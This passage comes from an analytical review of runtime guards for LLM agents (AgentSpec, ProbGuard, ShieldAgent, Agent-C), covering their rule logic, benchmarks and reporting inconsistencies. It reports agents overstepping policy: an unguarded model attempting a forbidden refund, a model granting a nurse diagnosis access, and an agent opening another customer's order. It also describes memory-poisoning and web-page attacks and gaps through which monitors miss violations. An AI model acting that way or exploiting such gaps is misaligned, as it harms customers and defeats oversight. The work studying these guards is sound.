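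The 100% driving result is weaker evidence than it appears. The scenarios and rules came from FixDrive, an earlier system for repairing faulty driving behaviour, and the predicates and responses also existed already. The test shows that AgentSpec can express those rules and carry them out. It also has little to do with language models, because Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no LLM, as Wang and Wei (2025) note in *ProbGuard*, a later system from the same group.

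### The time a check takes

AgentSpec adds too little delay for anyone to notice. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, which ran for an average of 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the household robot, which ran for an average of 9.82 seconds.

These figures exclude the time most responses take. Stopping the agent is practically immediate, but self-examination requires another call to a language model, and user inspection makes the agent wait for the user. A rule that often interrupts harmless work could therefore add minutes of delay, even though its check takes milliseconds. Predicates that query a database or analyse data flow would presumably also be slower.

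### Acting before the last step

An AgentSpec rule usually takes effect just before the dangerous action. That is early enough to stop a robot from pouring water, because the mug is still full. Wang and Wei argue that intervening at that point is often too late in other settings. A rule against collisions is of little use once the car can no longer brake in time. In another of their examples, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove is harmless, and so is going to the door for a parcel, but the risk grows while the agent is away.

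A developer can deal with some of these cases by setting an earlier limit, though someone still has to choose the margin. The collision rule does this by reacting at 10 metres, and a stove rule could call the agent back after eight minutes. ProbGuard instead estimates the risk from 30 recorded runs per task. It reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and learns how often one combination of facts leads to another. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

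Earlier intervention can reduce task completion and cause false alarms. In household tasks, the agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of tasks. With a threshold of 0.9 and an immediate halt, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but completion fell to 10.42%. When the monitor warned the model and let it plan again, unsafe behaviour was 14.07% and completion was 47.74%. An AgentSpec developer faces a similar choice between *stop* and *llm_self_examine*. In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe drives, but a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and 0.7 did so on all of them.

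Wang and Wei also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec and report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and needed less manual rule-writing. They give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec on the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which system prevents more harm.

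## ShieldAgent: a guard agent that checks rules taken from policy documents

An AgentSpec developer has to write every rule and every function that checks it, but many organisations already have written rules in handbooks and terms of use meant for people. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) presented *ShieldAgent* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It describes a guard, itself an LLM agent with its own tools and memory, that extracts rules from such documents and checks another agent's actions against them. They tested the guard mainly on web agents, which click and type on websites such as online shops or GitLab, a platform for software projects.

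*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of ShieldAgent. A developer supplies safety rules in English, for example that administrative staff may not read patients' diagnoses. For each case, a language model plans how to check the rules, turns the plan into Python code with the help of earlier examples and ready-made functions, and runs the code. With GPT-4, GuardAgent correctly judged 98.7% of 316 requests to a hospital database, and 90.0% of 200 web tasks under rules such as "no car rental without a driver's license". GPT-4 without the code step reached 97.5% and 82.5%. In one case, a model without the code step added the diagnosis database to a nurse's list of permitted databases and granted her access. Chen and colleagues object that GuardAgent still relies on the model's internal knowledge instead of explicitly enforcing an outside policy.

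### From a handbook to rule circuits

ShieldAgent's rules come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It goes through the document section by section and copies out each policy with its definitions, scope, exact wording and source. A second prompt has it translate each policy into rules over predicates. For example, GitLab's handbook forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorization. The published translation is

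(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data

Chen and colleagues classify "delete_data" as an action predicate and the other two as state predicates. The rule covers only deletion, so the policy needs more rules for the other three verbs. The meaning of "authorized" is also unclear, because its description, "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", could mean that the user has permission to delete the data or that she has given the agent permission to delete it. An employee may have the right to delete a file without having asked the agent to do so.

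GPT-4o then revises the rules in rounds. It rewrites predicates that the guard couldn't observe, splits compound rules and merges predicates that mean the same thing. When the budget is limited, it starts with the vaguest rules. The software estimates vagueness from embeddings. A predicate counts as vague if its meaning is close to that of many others, and a rule is as vague as its vaguest predicate. Human experts can correct the final rules, but this is optional.

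The translation prompt contains a logical error that such a review should catch. It tells GPT-4o to express "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need) → access_personal_data

The implication in this formula is reversed. Under it, authorized people with a legitimate need must access the data, and an unauthorized person who opens the data doesn't violate the rule, because the left side is false. The three GitLab rules that Chen and colleagues print don't repeat the mistake, but GPT-4o's prompt included this example for every translation.

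Finally, the software groups the rules by the action they govern. It clusters state predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar meanings, then attaches the related rules to each action. Chen and colleagues call each resulting group a rule circuit. The guard can then ignore the rules about buying products when an agent wants to delete data, which matters because the benchmark comes with 1,080 rules.

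### Checking one action

Suppose a web agent is about to delete a project's data on GitLab. The guard proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the action predicate, "delete_data", from the agent's output.
2. It retrieves the rule circuit for deletion.
3. For each rule, it looks up similar checks that worked before and plans how to find the truth values of the state predicates.
4. It carries out the plan with its tools. One operation searches the agent's earlier steps, another answers a yes-or-no question, and a third sends content to moderation services. For searches and yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models that read both text and images.
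5. It generates code that tests each rule against the truth values, runs the code and explains every violation.
6. It combines the rules by probabilistic inference and labels the action safe or unsafe.

The guard returns the label, the list of violated rules and the explanation. Each policy includes a reference to its source, so a person can trace a decision back to a passage in the handbook.

### The inference, with two weighted rules

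A stricter guard would block the action as soon as one rule failed. Chen and colleagues decided against this because some extracted rules may be inaccurate or unimportant, and absolute rules could then cause many false positives. They give each rule *r* a weight θᵣ instead and use a Markov logic network, a statistical model in which a situation is more probable the more heavily weighted rules it satisfies. With the state predicates fixed at the values the guard has found, the probability that goes with taking the action is

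P₁ = (1/Z) · exp(sum of θᵣ over all rules that hold if the agent acts)

P₀ is the same expression for the case in which the agent doesn't act. Z is a scaling constant. Chen and colleagues don't write it out, but since the state is given, the natural choice makes P₁ and P₀ add up to 1. The guard labels the action safe if

P₁ − P₀ ≥ ε

where the user sets the threshold ε.

Take the deletion rule with a weight of 2, and add an invented rule, "no deletion without a backup", with a weight of 0.5. If the agent doesn't delete anything, both rules hold and the sum is 2.5. If it deletes confidential data without authorization but with a backup, only the backup rule holds and the sum is 0.5. P₁ is then e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2.5), or 0.12. The other cases follow in the same way:

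| Situation | Rules the deletion violates | P₁ | P₀ | P₁ − P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized, backup exists | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Authorized, no backup | backup rule | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Confidential, not authorized, backup exists | deletion rule | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| Confidential, not authorized, no backup | both | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.85 |

With ε = −0.3, the guard allows an authorized user's deletion without a backup, even though it has found a violation. With ε = −0.1, it blocks all three violations.

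Both rules are prohibitions, which an agent can't violate by doing nothing. So as long as the weights are positive, the difference never rises above zero, and a positive ε would block even the harmless deletion in the first row. The strictest useful threshold for a circuit of prohibitions is therefore zero. If W is the total weight of the violated rules, the difference is −tanh(W/2), so ε sets how much violated weight to tolerate. With ε = −0.3, the limit is about 0.62.

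Training sets the weights using real or simulated actions labelled safe or unsafe. It penalises a negative difference for a safe action and a positive difference for an unsafe one. When the rules are prohibitions with positive weights, the difference is never positive, so the unsafe examples have no effect. Training can then only lower the weights of rules that safe actions violate. This should reduce false positives, as Chen and colleagues intended, but it doesn't raise the weight of a rule that catches real harm.

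ShieldAgent also has "physical rules", which relate facts about the state to one another. For example, GitLab classifies private data as "red data". Chen and colleagues expect these rules to make the guard more robust when it gets a truth value wrong. However, a physical rule doesn't involve the action, so in the formula above it adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out.

The idea works better in its original setting, the chatbot text filter in *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024). That filter gives each category of harm a probability instead of a fixed truth value, so rules that link the categories can change the result. In one example, the rules raised the probability that a prompt was unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63. ShieldAgent's predicates are either true or false, so a doubtful judgement counts as much as a certain one.

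### What "verifiable" covers

The steps differ in how far they depend on a model's judgement:

| Step | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Extract and revise the rules | GPT-4o, with optional human review |
| Group the rules by action | clustering software, partly using embeddings |
| Identify the action in the agent's output | language model |
| Retrieve the rule circuit | lookup |
| Plan the checks and assign truth values | language models, fine-tuned models and moderation services |
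| Write the checking code | language model |
| Run the code, compute P₁ − P₀ and compare it with ε | ordinary software |

Chen and colleagues call a rule verifiable if the guard can observe its predicates and determine whether each one is true or false. They say the guard formally verifies the rules, meaning that it runs model-checking code on these truth values. For the deletion rule, the code evaluates a single Boolean expression.

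The result is reliable only if the truth values are right and the code expresses the rule correctly. The check can't establish that the data was confidential or that the rule matches the handbook. It also doesn't determine the final label, because the weights can let a violation pass. Yang and colleagues could take the truth values from their simulator, but ShieldAgent has to infer facts such as the user's consent from a web page and a record of earlier steps.

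### Rules about one action

Chen and colleagues describe their rules as LTL over finite traces. Their appendix defines the temporal operators "always", "sometimes", "next" and "until", and the translation prompt lists the same operators for GPT-4o. But the three GitLab rules they print contain no temporal operators. These rules concern deleting confidential data, creating illegal content and sending the user information that doesn't match its source, and all have the form "condition → not action". The shorter examples elsewhere in the paper have no temporal operators either.

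The checking procedure also focuses on the present step. The guard stores one truth value per predicate and uses the formula to compare acting now with not acting now. Checking a rule with "until" would require truth values for every step so far. Some of the 1,080 rules may contain temporal operators, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many.

As in AgentSpec, the history can enter through a predicate. The shop's identification rule would become

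¬customer_identified → ¬open_order

and the guard would search the earlier steps to decide whether "customer_identified" is true. In AgentSpec, a developer writes a Python function for this, which returns the same answer every time for the same trace. ShieldAgent saves the developer that work, but a model now has to read the history, and it could mistake a failed lookup for a successful one.

### ShieldAgent-Bench

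Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench. They created its 960 instructions by adding sensitive details, such as access tokens, to task templates from two existing web benchmarks, WebArena and ST-WebAgentBench. The tasks run in six environments: an online shop, a content management system, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab, a map service and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations.

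A web agent called AWM carried out the instructions. In the safe trajectories, it complied with every policy. To produce the unsafe ones, Chen and colleagues attacked the agent with AgentPoison, which plants malicious examples in its memory or knowledge base, and AdvWeb, which secretly manipulates elements of the web page. They adapted both attacks to make the agent violate at least one extracted policy per instruction. Human annotators then reviewed each trajectory's label and list of violated policies.

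The unsafe trajectories fall into seven risk categories:

- access restriction, such as entering an area the user may not use
- content restriction, such as exposing private data
- hallucination
- instruction adherence
- operational restriction, such as acting without a required permission
- typical error patterns, such as endless loops
- long-term risks, such as repeated failed logins that lock an account

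The paper gives inconsistent figures for the benchmark's size. The breakdown by environment lists 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe trajectories, or 3,110 in total, with GitLab the largest environment at 900. The main text describes all 3,110 as unsafe, while the abstract gives 3,000 pairs of instructions and trajectories and the introduction gives 2,000. The breakdown is probably the most reliable because it is the most detailed and its sum matches the total given elsewhere.

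A more serious limitation of the design is that the attacks target policies that Chen and colleagues had already extracted, and the guard's rules come from the same kind of extraction. If GPT-4o missed a passage in a handbook, the benchmark would probably contain no violation of it, so a high score doesn't show that the rules cover the whole document.

### Results on recorded trajectories

Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with GuardAgent, direct prompting and rule traversal, and gave all four guards the same policies. In direct prompting, GPT-4o receives the complete policy and gives a verdict in one query. In rule traversal, GPT-4o checks each rule in a separate query, and the guard flags the trajectory if any check finds a violation. The table averages the results for the two attacks. A false positive is a safe trajectory that the guard labels unsafe, and rule recall is the share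 of violated rules that the guard identifies.

| Guard | Accuracy | False positives | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule traversal | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is the most accurate and raises the fewest false alarms. It beat GuardAgent, the stronger baseline on average, by eight percentage points. The 11.3% gain in the abstract is relative to rule traversal. The results section gives 10.2%, which matches the relative gain over rule traversal for the memory attack alone.

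The published savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are also relative to rule traversal. Compared with GuardAgent, ShieldAgent used 27% fewer queries and 46% less time. Direct prompting was about five times as fast as ShieldAgent but much less accurate.

Chen and colleagues don't report what share of unsafe trajectories each guard missed, but their other figures allow an estimate. If half the trajectories were safe, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones, GuardAgent 21% and direct prompting 44%. ShieldAgent is therefore useful as a filter, but it doesn't offer the guarantee that a correct automaton gives when its inputs are correct.

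Rule traversal raises many false alarms because one wrong answer is enough to flag a safe trajectory. With about 29 independent questions, an error rate of 0.6% per question would produce a false-positive rate of 16.6%. ShieldAgent's weights and smaller rule circuits could both reduce that rate.

Chen and colleagues publish no ablation that removes a component, so it is unclear which of the two helped more. They only track the number of rules, the number of predicates and a vagueness score judged by GPT-4o over rounds of revision to the GitLab rules. The gain could also come from the fine-tuned models, which none of the baselines had.

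ShieldAgent did worst on hallucination, with about 86% accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the outside knowledge that such cases often require. On long-term risks, it reached 91.3% under the memory attack and 92.0% under the web-page attack, close to its overall average. So it apparently handles some problems that develop over several steps, even though its formulas mostly concern a single step.

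### Results on other benchmarks

Results were similar on three existing benchmarks. ST-WebAgentBench has 234 web tasks with simple safety constraints, VWA-Adv has 200 tasks with manipulated text or images, and AgentHarm has 110 malicious tasks for general agents.

| Benchmark and measure | Direct prompting | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench: accuracy | 74.1% | 84.0% | 91.1% |
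| ST-WebAgentBench: false positives | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| VWA-Adv: accuracy | 90.3% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| VWA-Adv: false positives | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| AgentHarm: accuracy | 76.9% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| AgentHarm: false positives | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The average lead over the better baseline is 6.5 percentage points, but the paper gives 7.4% and the project page, *Shielding Agents via Verifiable Safety Policy Reasoning*, gives 9.4%. These benchmarks originally contained only task instructions. Chen and colleagues had to add the policies and trajectories themselves, which makes the tests less independent than their names suggest. In the caption of the detailed AgentHarm table, they also write that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 in alternating directions, without giving a reason. This is odd, but the change is too small to affect the ranking.

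Another model is also called ShieldAgent, so independent tests under that name may not be of this guard agent. *AgentAuditor* (2025) evaluates the other model, a safety judge from the developers of AgentSafetyBench, and the "ShieldAgent-THU" in *StepGuard* (2026) appears to be that model too.

### Results with a running agent

The tests above used recorded trajectories. In another experiment, ShieldAgent checked the AWM agent's actions step by step and gave it feedback so the agent could correct itself. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent followed the policies in the tasks it completed.

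| Environment | Agent alone | With GuardAgent | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent raised average compliance from 45% to 64%. On GitLab it more than doubled compliance, but about half of the completed tasks there still violated a policy. The guard may have missed some violations, or the agent may not have acted on the feedback. Chen and colleagues say the guard verifies actions and advises the agent, but they don't say it blocked the actions it labelled unsafe.

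The paper also doesn't report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the guard. The compliance rate counts only completed tasks, so it would rise if the guard made the agent abandon risky ones. The gain may therefore have come partly from the agent doing less useful work.

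## Agent-C: checking temporal rules while the model writes the tool call

ShieldAgent uses a language model to judge from the history whether the customer has identified herself. Agent-C, described in a December 2025 preprint by Kamath and colleagues, takes that fact from the recorded trace and the shop's database, then uses an SMT solver to determine whether the next call may run. The abstract of a later version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 conference, describes the same design and compliance rates but gives lower utility figures.

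### Five predicates

A developer writes rules with five predicates about tool calls and can join them with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, P and Q stand for tools.

| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P) | every call to P meets a condition | the agent never deletes the root folder |
| Exists(P) | at least one call to P meets a condition | the agent creates a certain resource |
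| Before(P, Q) | whenever the agent calls P, it has called Q earlier | it opens a file before reading it |
| After(P, Q) | whenever the agent calls P, it calls Q later | it closes every file it opens |
| Seq(P, Q) | the agent calls P and, at some later point, Q | it uses a resource and then disposes of it |

The last three predicates can compare the arguments of the two calls, so a rule can require the agent to close the same file it opened. The Before predicate requires a call to Q only if the agent calls P, while Seq requires both calls in every run.

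Forall and Before are safety properties, so the monitor can block the call that would break them. Exists, After and Seq each contain an eventuality, so Agent-C can usually react to a breach only when the run ends. The negation of Seq is a safety property. For example, Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file becomes ¬Seq(read file, send message).

A rule may refer to the result of an earlier call, but not to the result of the proposed call or a later one, because those results don't exist yet. Kamath and colleagues therefore don't allow results or tool data in Seq or in a negated Before.

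### Facts from outside the trace

One of the shop's policies requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The trace may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks this up through the tools' read-only functions, which Kamath and colleagues call projection functions. One compares a proposed payment method with the one on record for the order. Others return an order's owner or status.

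Agent-C works out in advance which functions the rules for each tool need. When the model has completed a call, Agent-C runs these functions and stores the results in the trace next to the call. The solver receives only these results, so it doesn't matter how a tool stores its data.

The data must not change between the fetch and the call, an interval that can last as long as the solver takes. In a real shop, the warehouse might ship an order just after Agent-C records it as pending. The agent would then cancel a shipped order unless the cancellation tool checked the status again.

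### The identification rule in the solver

With shorter names, the published rule for opening an order is

```
Before(open_order(o), True,
       f: identify(email),
       output(f) ≠ "user not found"
         and owner(o) = output(f)
         and order_exists(o))
```

"True" means that the rule applies to every opening, whatever the order. The label *f* lets the condition refer to the result of the identification call. This is the rule with variables from the first section, plus a check that the order exists. Agent-C translates it into first-order logic over numbered positions in the trace:

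for every position t at which the agent opens an order o, there is an earlier position t′ at which it called *identify*, and the output at t′ is not "user not found" and equals the owner of o recorded at t, and o exists

To check a proposed call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and passes the solver this formula, the recorded facts about every event so far, and two axioms, which state that the run eventually ends and that nothing happens after the end. The formulas do not specify which events follow the proposed call, and the solver looks for any continuation that satisfies them all.

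Suppose again that order 88 belongs to user 17 and order 91 to user 23:

| Trace so far | Proposed call | Owner fetched | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | open order 88 | user 17 | unsatisfiable |
| identify: "user not found" | open order 88 | user 17 | unsatisfiable |
| identify: user 17 | open order 88 | user 17 | satisfiable |
| identify: user 17 | open order 91 | user 23 | unsatisfiable |

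In the first row, the opening would be the first event, so no identification can precede it, whatever calls come later. In the second row, the only earlier identification returned the error message. In the third row, the identification meets every condition, and the solver can complete the trace by ending the run. In the last row, the owner and the identified user differ.

Kamath and colleagues describe a run with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in which the customer gave an order number and asked for an exchange. The model first proposed opening the order, and the solver found the resulting trace unsatisfiable. In the next round the model identified the customer by name and postcode, then completed the exchange.

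### Backtracking and asking again

With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probability of every possible next token and can control the text as the model writes it:

1. The model writes the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes it and has the model write it again.
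3. Once the call has all its required arguments, Agent-C fetches the tool data and queries the solver.
4. If the answer is "satisfiable", the tool runner executes the call. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool name and starts again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a dummy tool named *emit_error*, which only adds the possible reasons for the failure to the prompt for the next step.

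In Agent-C's published algorithm, the solver receives only complete calls, although Kamath and colleagues write that Agent-C can also check partial calls against the policy. Agent-C repairs a type error by deleting a single argument, but it discards the whole call if the call breaks a rule. Backtracking still saves work because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so Agent-C can't backtrack inside their output. Instead, it lets the model write the whole call, checks it in the same way and resends the entire prompt if the check fails. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo write in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) that Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model, but this applies only to the backtracking procedure.

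A comparison on Qwen3-8B shows what the coarser procedure costs. The token counts are averages per request to the agent.

| Tasks and procedure | Utility | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, backtracking | 42.1% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail, asking again | 36.5% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline, backtracking | 39.3% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline, asking again | 36.7% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

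Both procedures achieved 100% compliance because both execute a call only after the same check. But on the airline tasks, asking the model again wasted more than half of its output.

Retrying with an unchanged prompt may also achieve little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so it would probably propose the same call each time. The useful correction would then come from the error message after the last attempt. Anand and colleagues argue that guards of this type can't give rich guidance because they can't interpret results in natural language. The tools in these tests return fixed strings, which a rule can compare exactly. But if a developer reworded "user not found", a rule that excluded only the old wording would treat a failed lookup as a success. The rule above would still work because it also compares the result with the owner.

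### When the solver gives no answer

The solver, Microsoft's Z3, returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". Kamath and colleagues limit each query to two minutes. Agent-C treats a timeout like "unsatisfiable" and discards the call, so a timeout can't let a violation through. But it can block a permitted call, and a customer might wait through several two-minute attempts before the agent does anything. If the check at the end of a run times out, the run ends with an error status even if it broke no rule.

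The paper doesn't report how often timeouts occurred. They may be rare with Before rules, because the past is fixed and the solver can satisfy the rest by ending the run. Rules that combine several eventualities with conditions on strings would be harder for the solver.

Automata avoid the problem, since each call needs only one transition. Xiao and colleagues return to automata in their monitor, ContrAgent. It uses the current call and the stored session data to determine whether each basic statement is true, then passes only those truth values to the automaton, so there is no solver query that could time out.

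### What the theorems guarantee

Kamath and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first, which they call soundness, is that if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call. They prove this by checking each place where the algorithm can return a call. The call is either one that the solver has found satisfiable or the dummy error call, which no rule mentions.

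The second theorem covers whole runs and guarantees that every run that starts from an empty trace and ends in the "safe" state complies with the rules. It doesn't cover runs that fail the solver's check of the end marker, for instance because a file is still open, and so end in the "error" state. The individual calls in such a run have still passed their own checks, so the unmet requirement is normally an eventuality, meaning something that must happen before the run ends.

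Both theorems take the rules as given. Agent-C can't enforce a rule the developer forgot, and it enforces an incorrect rule as written. The theorems also assume that the projection functions return the true state and that this state doesn't change before the call. The functions must also cover all the relevant data, since a tool might change data that no function reads.

"Compliant" here means only that some continuation satisfies the rules. The solver can assume any results for future calls, including ones the real tools won't return. Suppose the agent may try to identify the customer only once, may open an order only after a successful identification, and must open an order before the run ends. The solver permits the identification call because it might succeed. If it fails, no continuation can satisfy all three rules, and the run can end only in the error state.

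This example seems to contradict a step in the published proof, that adding a tool's result never makes a compliant trace non-compliant. The second theorem still holds because the run can't reach the safe end state. Anand and colleagues' MENTOR instead models the run as a game in which the environment chooses each result, and marks a call as unsafe if it makes a later violation unavoidable. Rules made only of Forall and Before don't cause this problem, since an agent can always comply by stopping.

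Eventualities also cause a problem in conversations. As written, the algorithm treats any text without a tool call as the end of a run and, if an eventuality is still open, returns an error instead of the text. A customer-service agent has to send the customer several messages, so under a rule such as "close every file you open", asking the customer a question while a file was open would end the run with an error. The implementation may handle this differently. Before rules don't cause this problem.

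### The customer-service tests

τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer from a written script, and the agent has to find the right records and make the right changes. Each setting comes with a policy document. The airline's document warns that the booking software doesn't check some of the rules, such as when a customer may cancel, so a forbidden call would go through. Kamath and colleagues translated both documents into Agent-C rules by hand. They also tested retail rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

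The Agent-C evaluation added 17 adversarial tasks to each setting. In these tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, the customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account although she paid by credit card, and the script has her complain if the agent refuses. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed her to a human.

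The agents used three sizes of Qwen3 and two commercial models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. For the Qwen3 models, they compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, which received the policy documents in English, and AgentSpec, for which they encoded the policy in its rule language. Both guards blocked calls they judged to be violations and returned an error message.

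The AgentSpec results therefore depend partly on how well AgentSpec's competitors wrote its rules. In one adversarial run, the AgentSpec agent identified a customer and then tried to get details of another customer's order. A Python predicate could presumably have caught this, so the problem may have been the rules rather than the rule language.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Each cell gives the compliance rate followed by utility, the share of runs in which the agent both complied and completed the task.

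| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% / 25.5% | 77.1% / 9.6% | 84.1% / 37.4% | 100% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 31.4% / 17.5% | 79.8% / 8.4% | 85.2% / 32.0% | 100% / 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% / 11.3% | 69.2% / 7.2% | 85.8% / 29.4% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 80.5% |
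| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 17.3% | 69.4% / 17.0% | 79.3% / 38.7% | 100% / 35.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 30.7% / 14.7% | 74.7% / 24.0% | 73.3% / 34.0% | 100% / 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% / 12.0% | 65.8% / 16.8% | 65.3% / 26.7% | 100% / 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 42.0% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 43.5% |
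| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 38.0% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 42.8% |

Kamath and colleagues left the other guards out of the tests on commercial models because those guards can't guarantee compliance. This is a weak reason, since a comparison is meant to measure that difference.

Agent-C had the highest utility in every row except the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec reached 38.67% and Agent-C 35.83%. The difference is between one and two tasks out of 50, and the paper doesn't explain it. The definition of utility can't be the cause, because it favours the guard with the higher compliance rate. With Agent-C, the smallest Qwen3 model also did better on the airline tasks than the largest, so gaps of a few points here probably mean little.

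This definition also affects the other comparisons, because a run that breaks a rule doesn't count toward utility even if the agent completes the task. An agent may open an order too early and still return the right camera, for example. On retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard complied and finished in 76.5% of runs and broke a rule in another 7.0%. Some of those rule-breaking runs may also have finished the task, so its overall completion rate could be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. With Agent-C, the agent completed 80.5% of tasks. The guard increased the share of tasks finished within the rules but may have lowered the share finished overall.

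Some of the gains are too large for this explanation. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed 53.3% of retail tasks, while DynaGuard could have completed at most 32.5% even if every run with a violation had succeeded. Agent-C also exceeded DynaGuard's maximum on retail tasks with the two smaller models. DynaGuard rejected many calls, and its retail utility was lower than with no guard. Agent-C exceeded AgentSpec's maximum on retail tasks only with Qwen3-14B, where Agent-C completed 52.8% and AgentSpec could have completed at most 46.8%.

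With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Kamath and colleagues call the overhead modest, but it was larger for the smaller models. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B took 331 seconds with Agent-C and 149 without. These figures combine solver time with the time an agent spends on extra steps because it no longer gives up or breaks a rule.

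### Where the 77.4% and 83.7% come from

According to the abstract, Agent-C raises compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Neither starting figure appears in the paper's result tables, but both match the rate obtained by pooling all 199 tasks, ordinary and adversarial. The fractions below occur because each figure is averaged over three trials.

| Tasks without a guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in | GPT-5 complied in |
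|---|---|---|
| 115 ordinary retail | 107 | 105.7 |
| 50 ordinary airline | 35 | 35.7 |
| 17 adversarial retail | 4 | 12 |
| 17 adversarial airline | 8 | 13.3 |
| All 199 | 154 (77.4%) | 166.7 (83.7%) |

On the ordinary tasks, the two models are almost equal at 86.1% and 85.7%. GPT-5's lead comes from the adversarial tasks, and the overall rate depends on how many of these the test includes. The 37.79% average for unguarded open-weight models also combines ordinary and adversarial tasks.

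The *Agent-C* project web page (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the pooled rates as results for ordinary retail tasks, which contradicts the 93.0% and 91.9% in the paper. The utility figures also changed between versions. The preprint's abstract gives a rise from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The conference abstract gives 66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%, respectively. The later figures are the ones to use because they match a pooling of the 165 ordinary tasks.

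### What 100% compliance measures

Kamath and colleagues measured compliance by checking each finished trace against the same policies Agent-C had enforced during the run. If the theorems hold and the software works, the result has to be 100%. The tests therefore confirm that the implementation works as designed across five models and 199 tasks, but they provide much less evidence about whether the rules capture the policy documents.

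For example, the policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card", but the published refund rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". It doesn't check whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the return tool or another rule catches this, a refund to someone else's gift card would count as compliant.

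The policy also limits the agent to helping one customer per conversation. The rule for opening orders doesn't enforce this limit by itself. It would let the agent identify user 17 by email, open order 88, then identify user 23 by email and open order 91. Another rule could forbid this.

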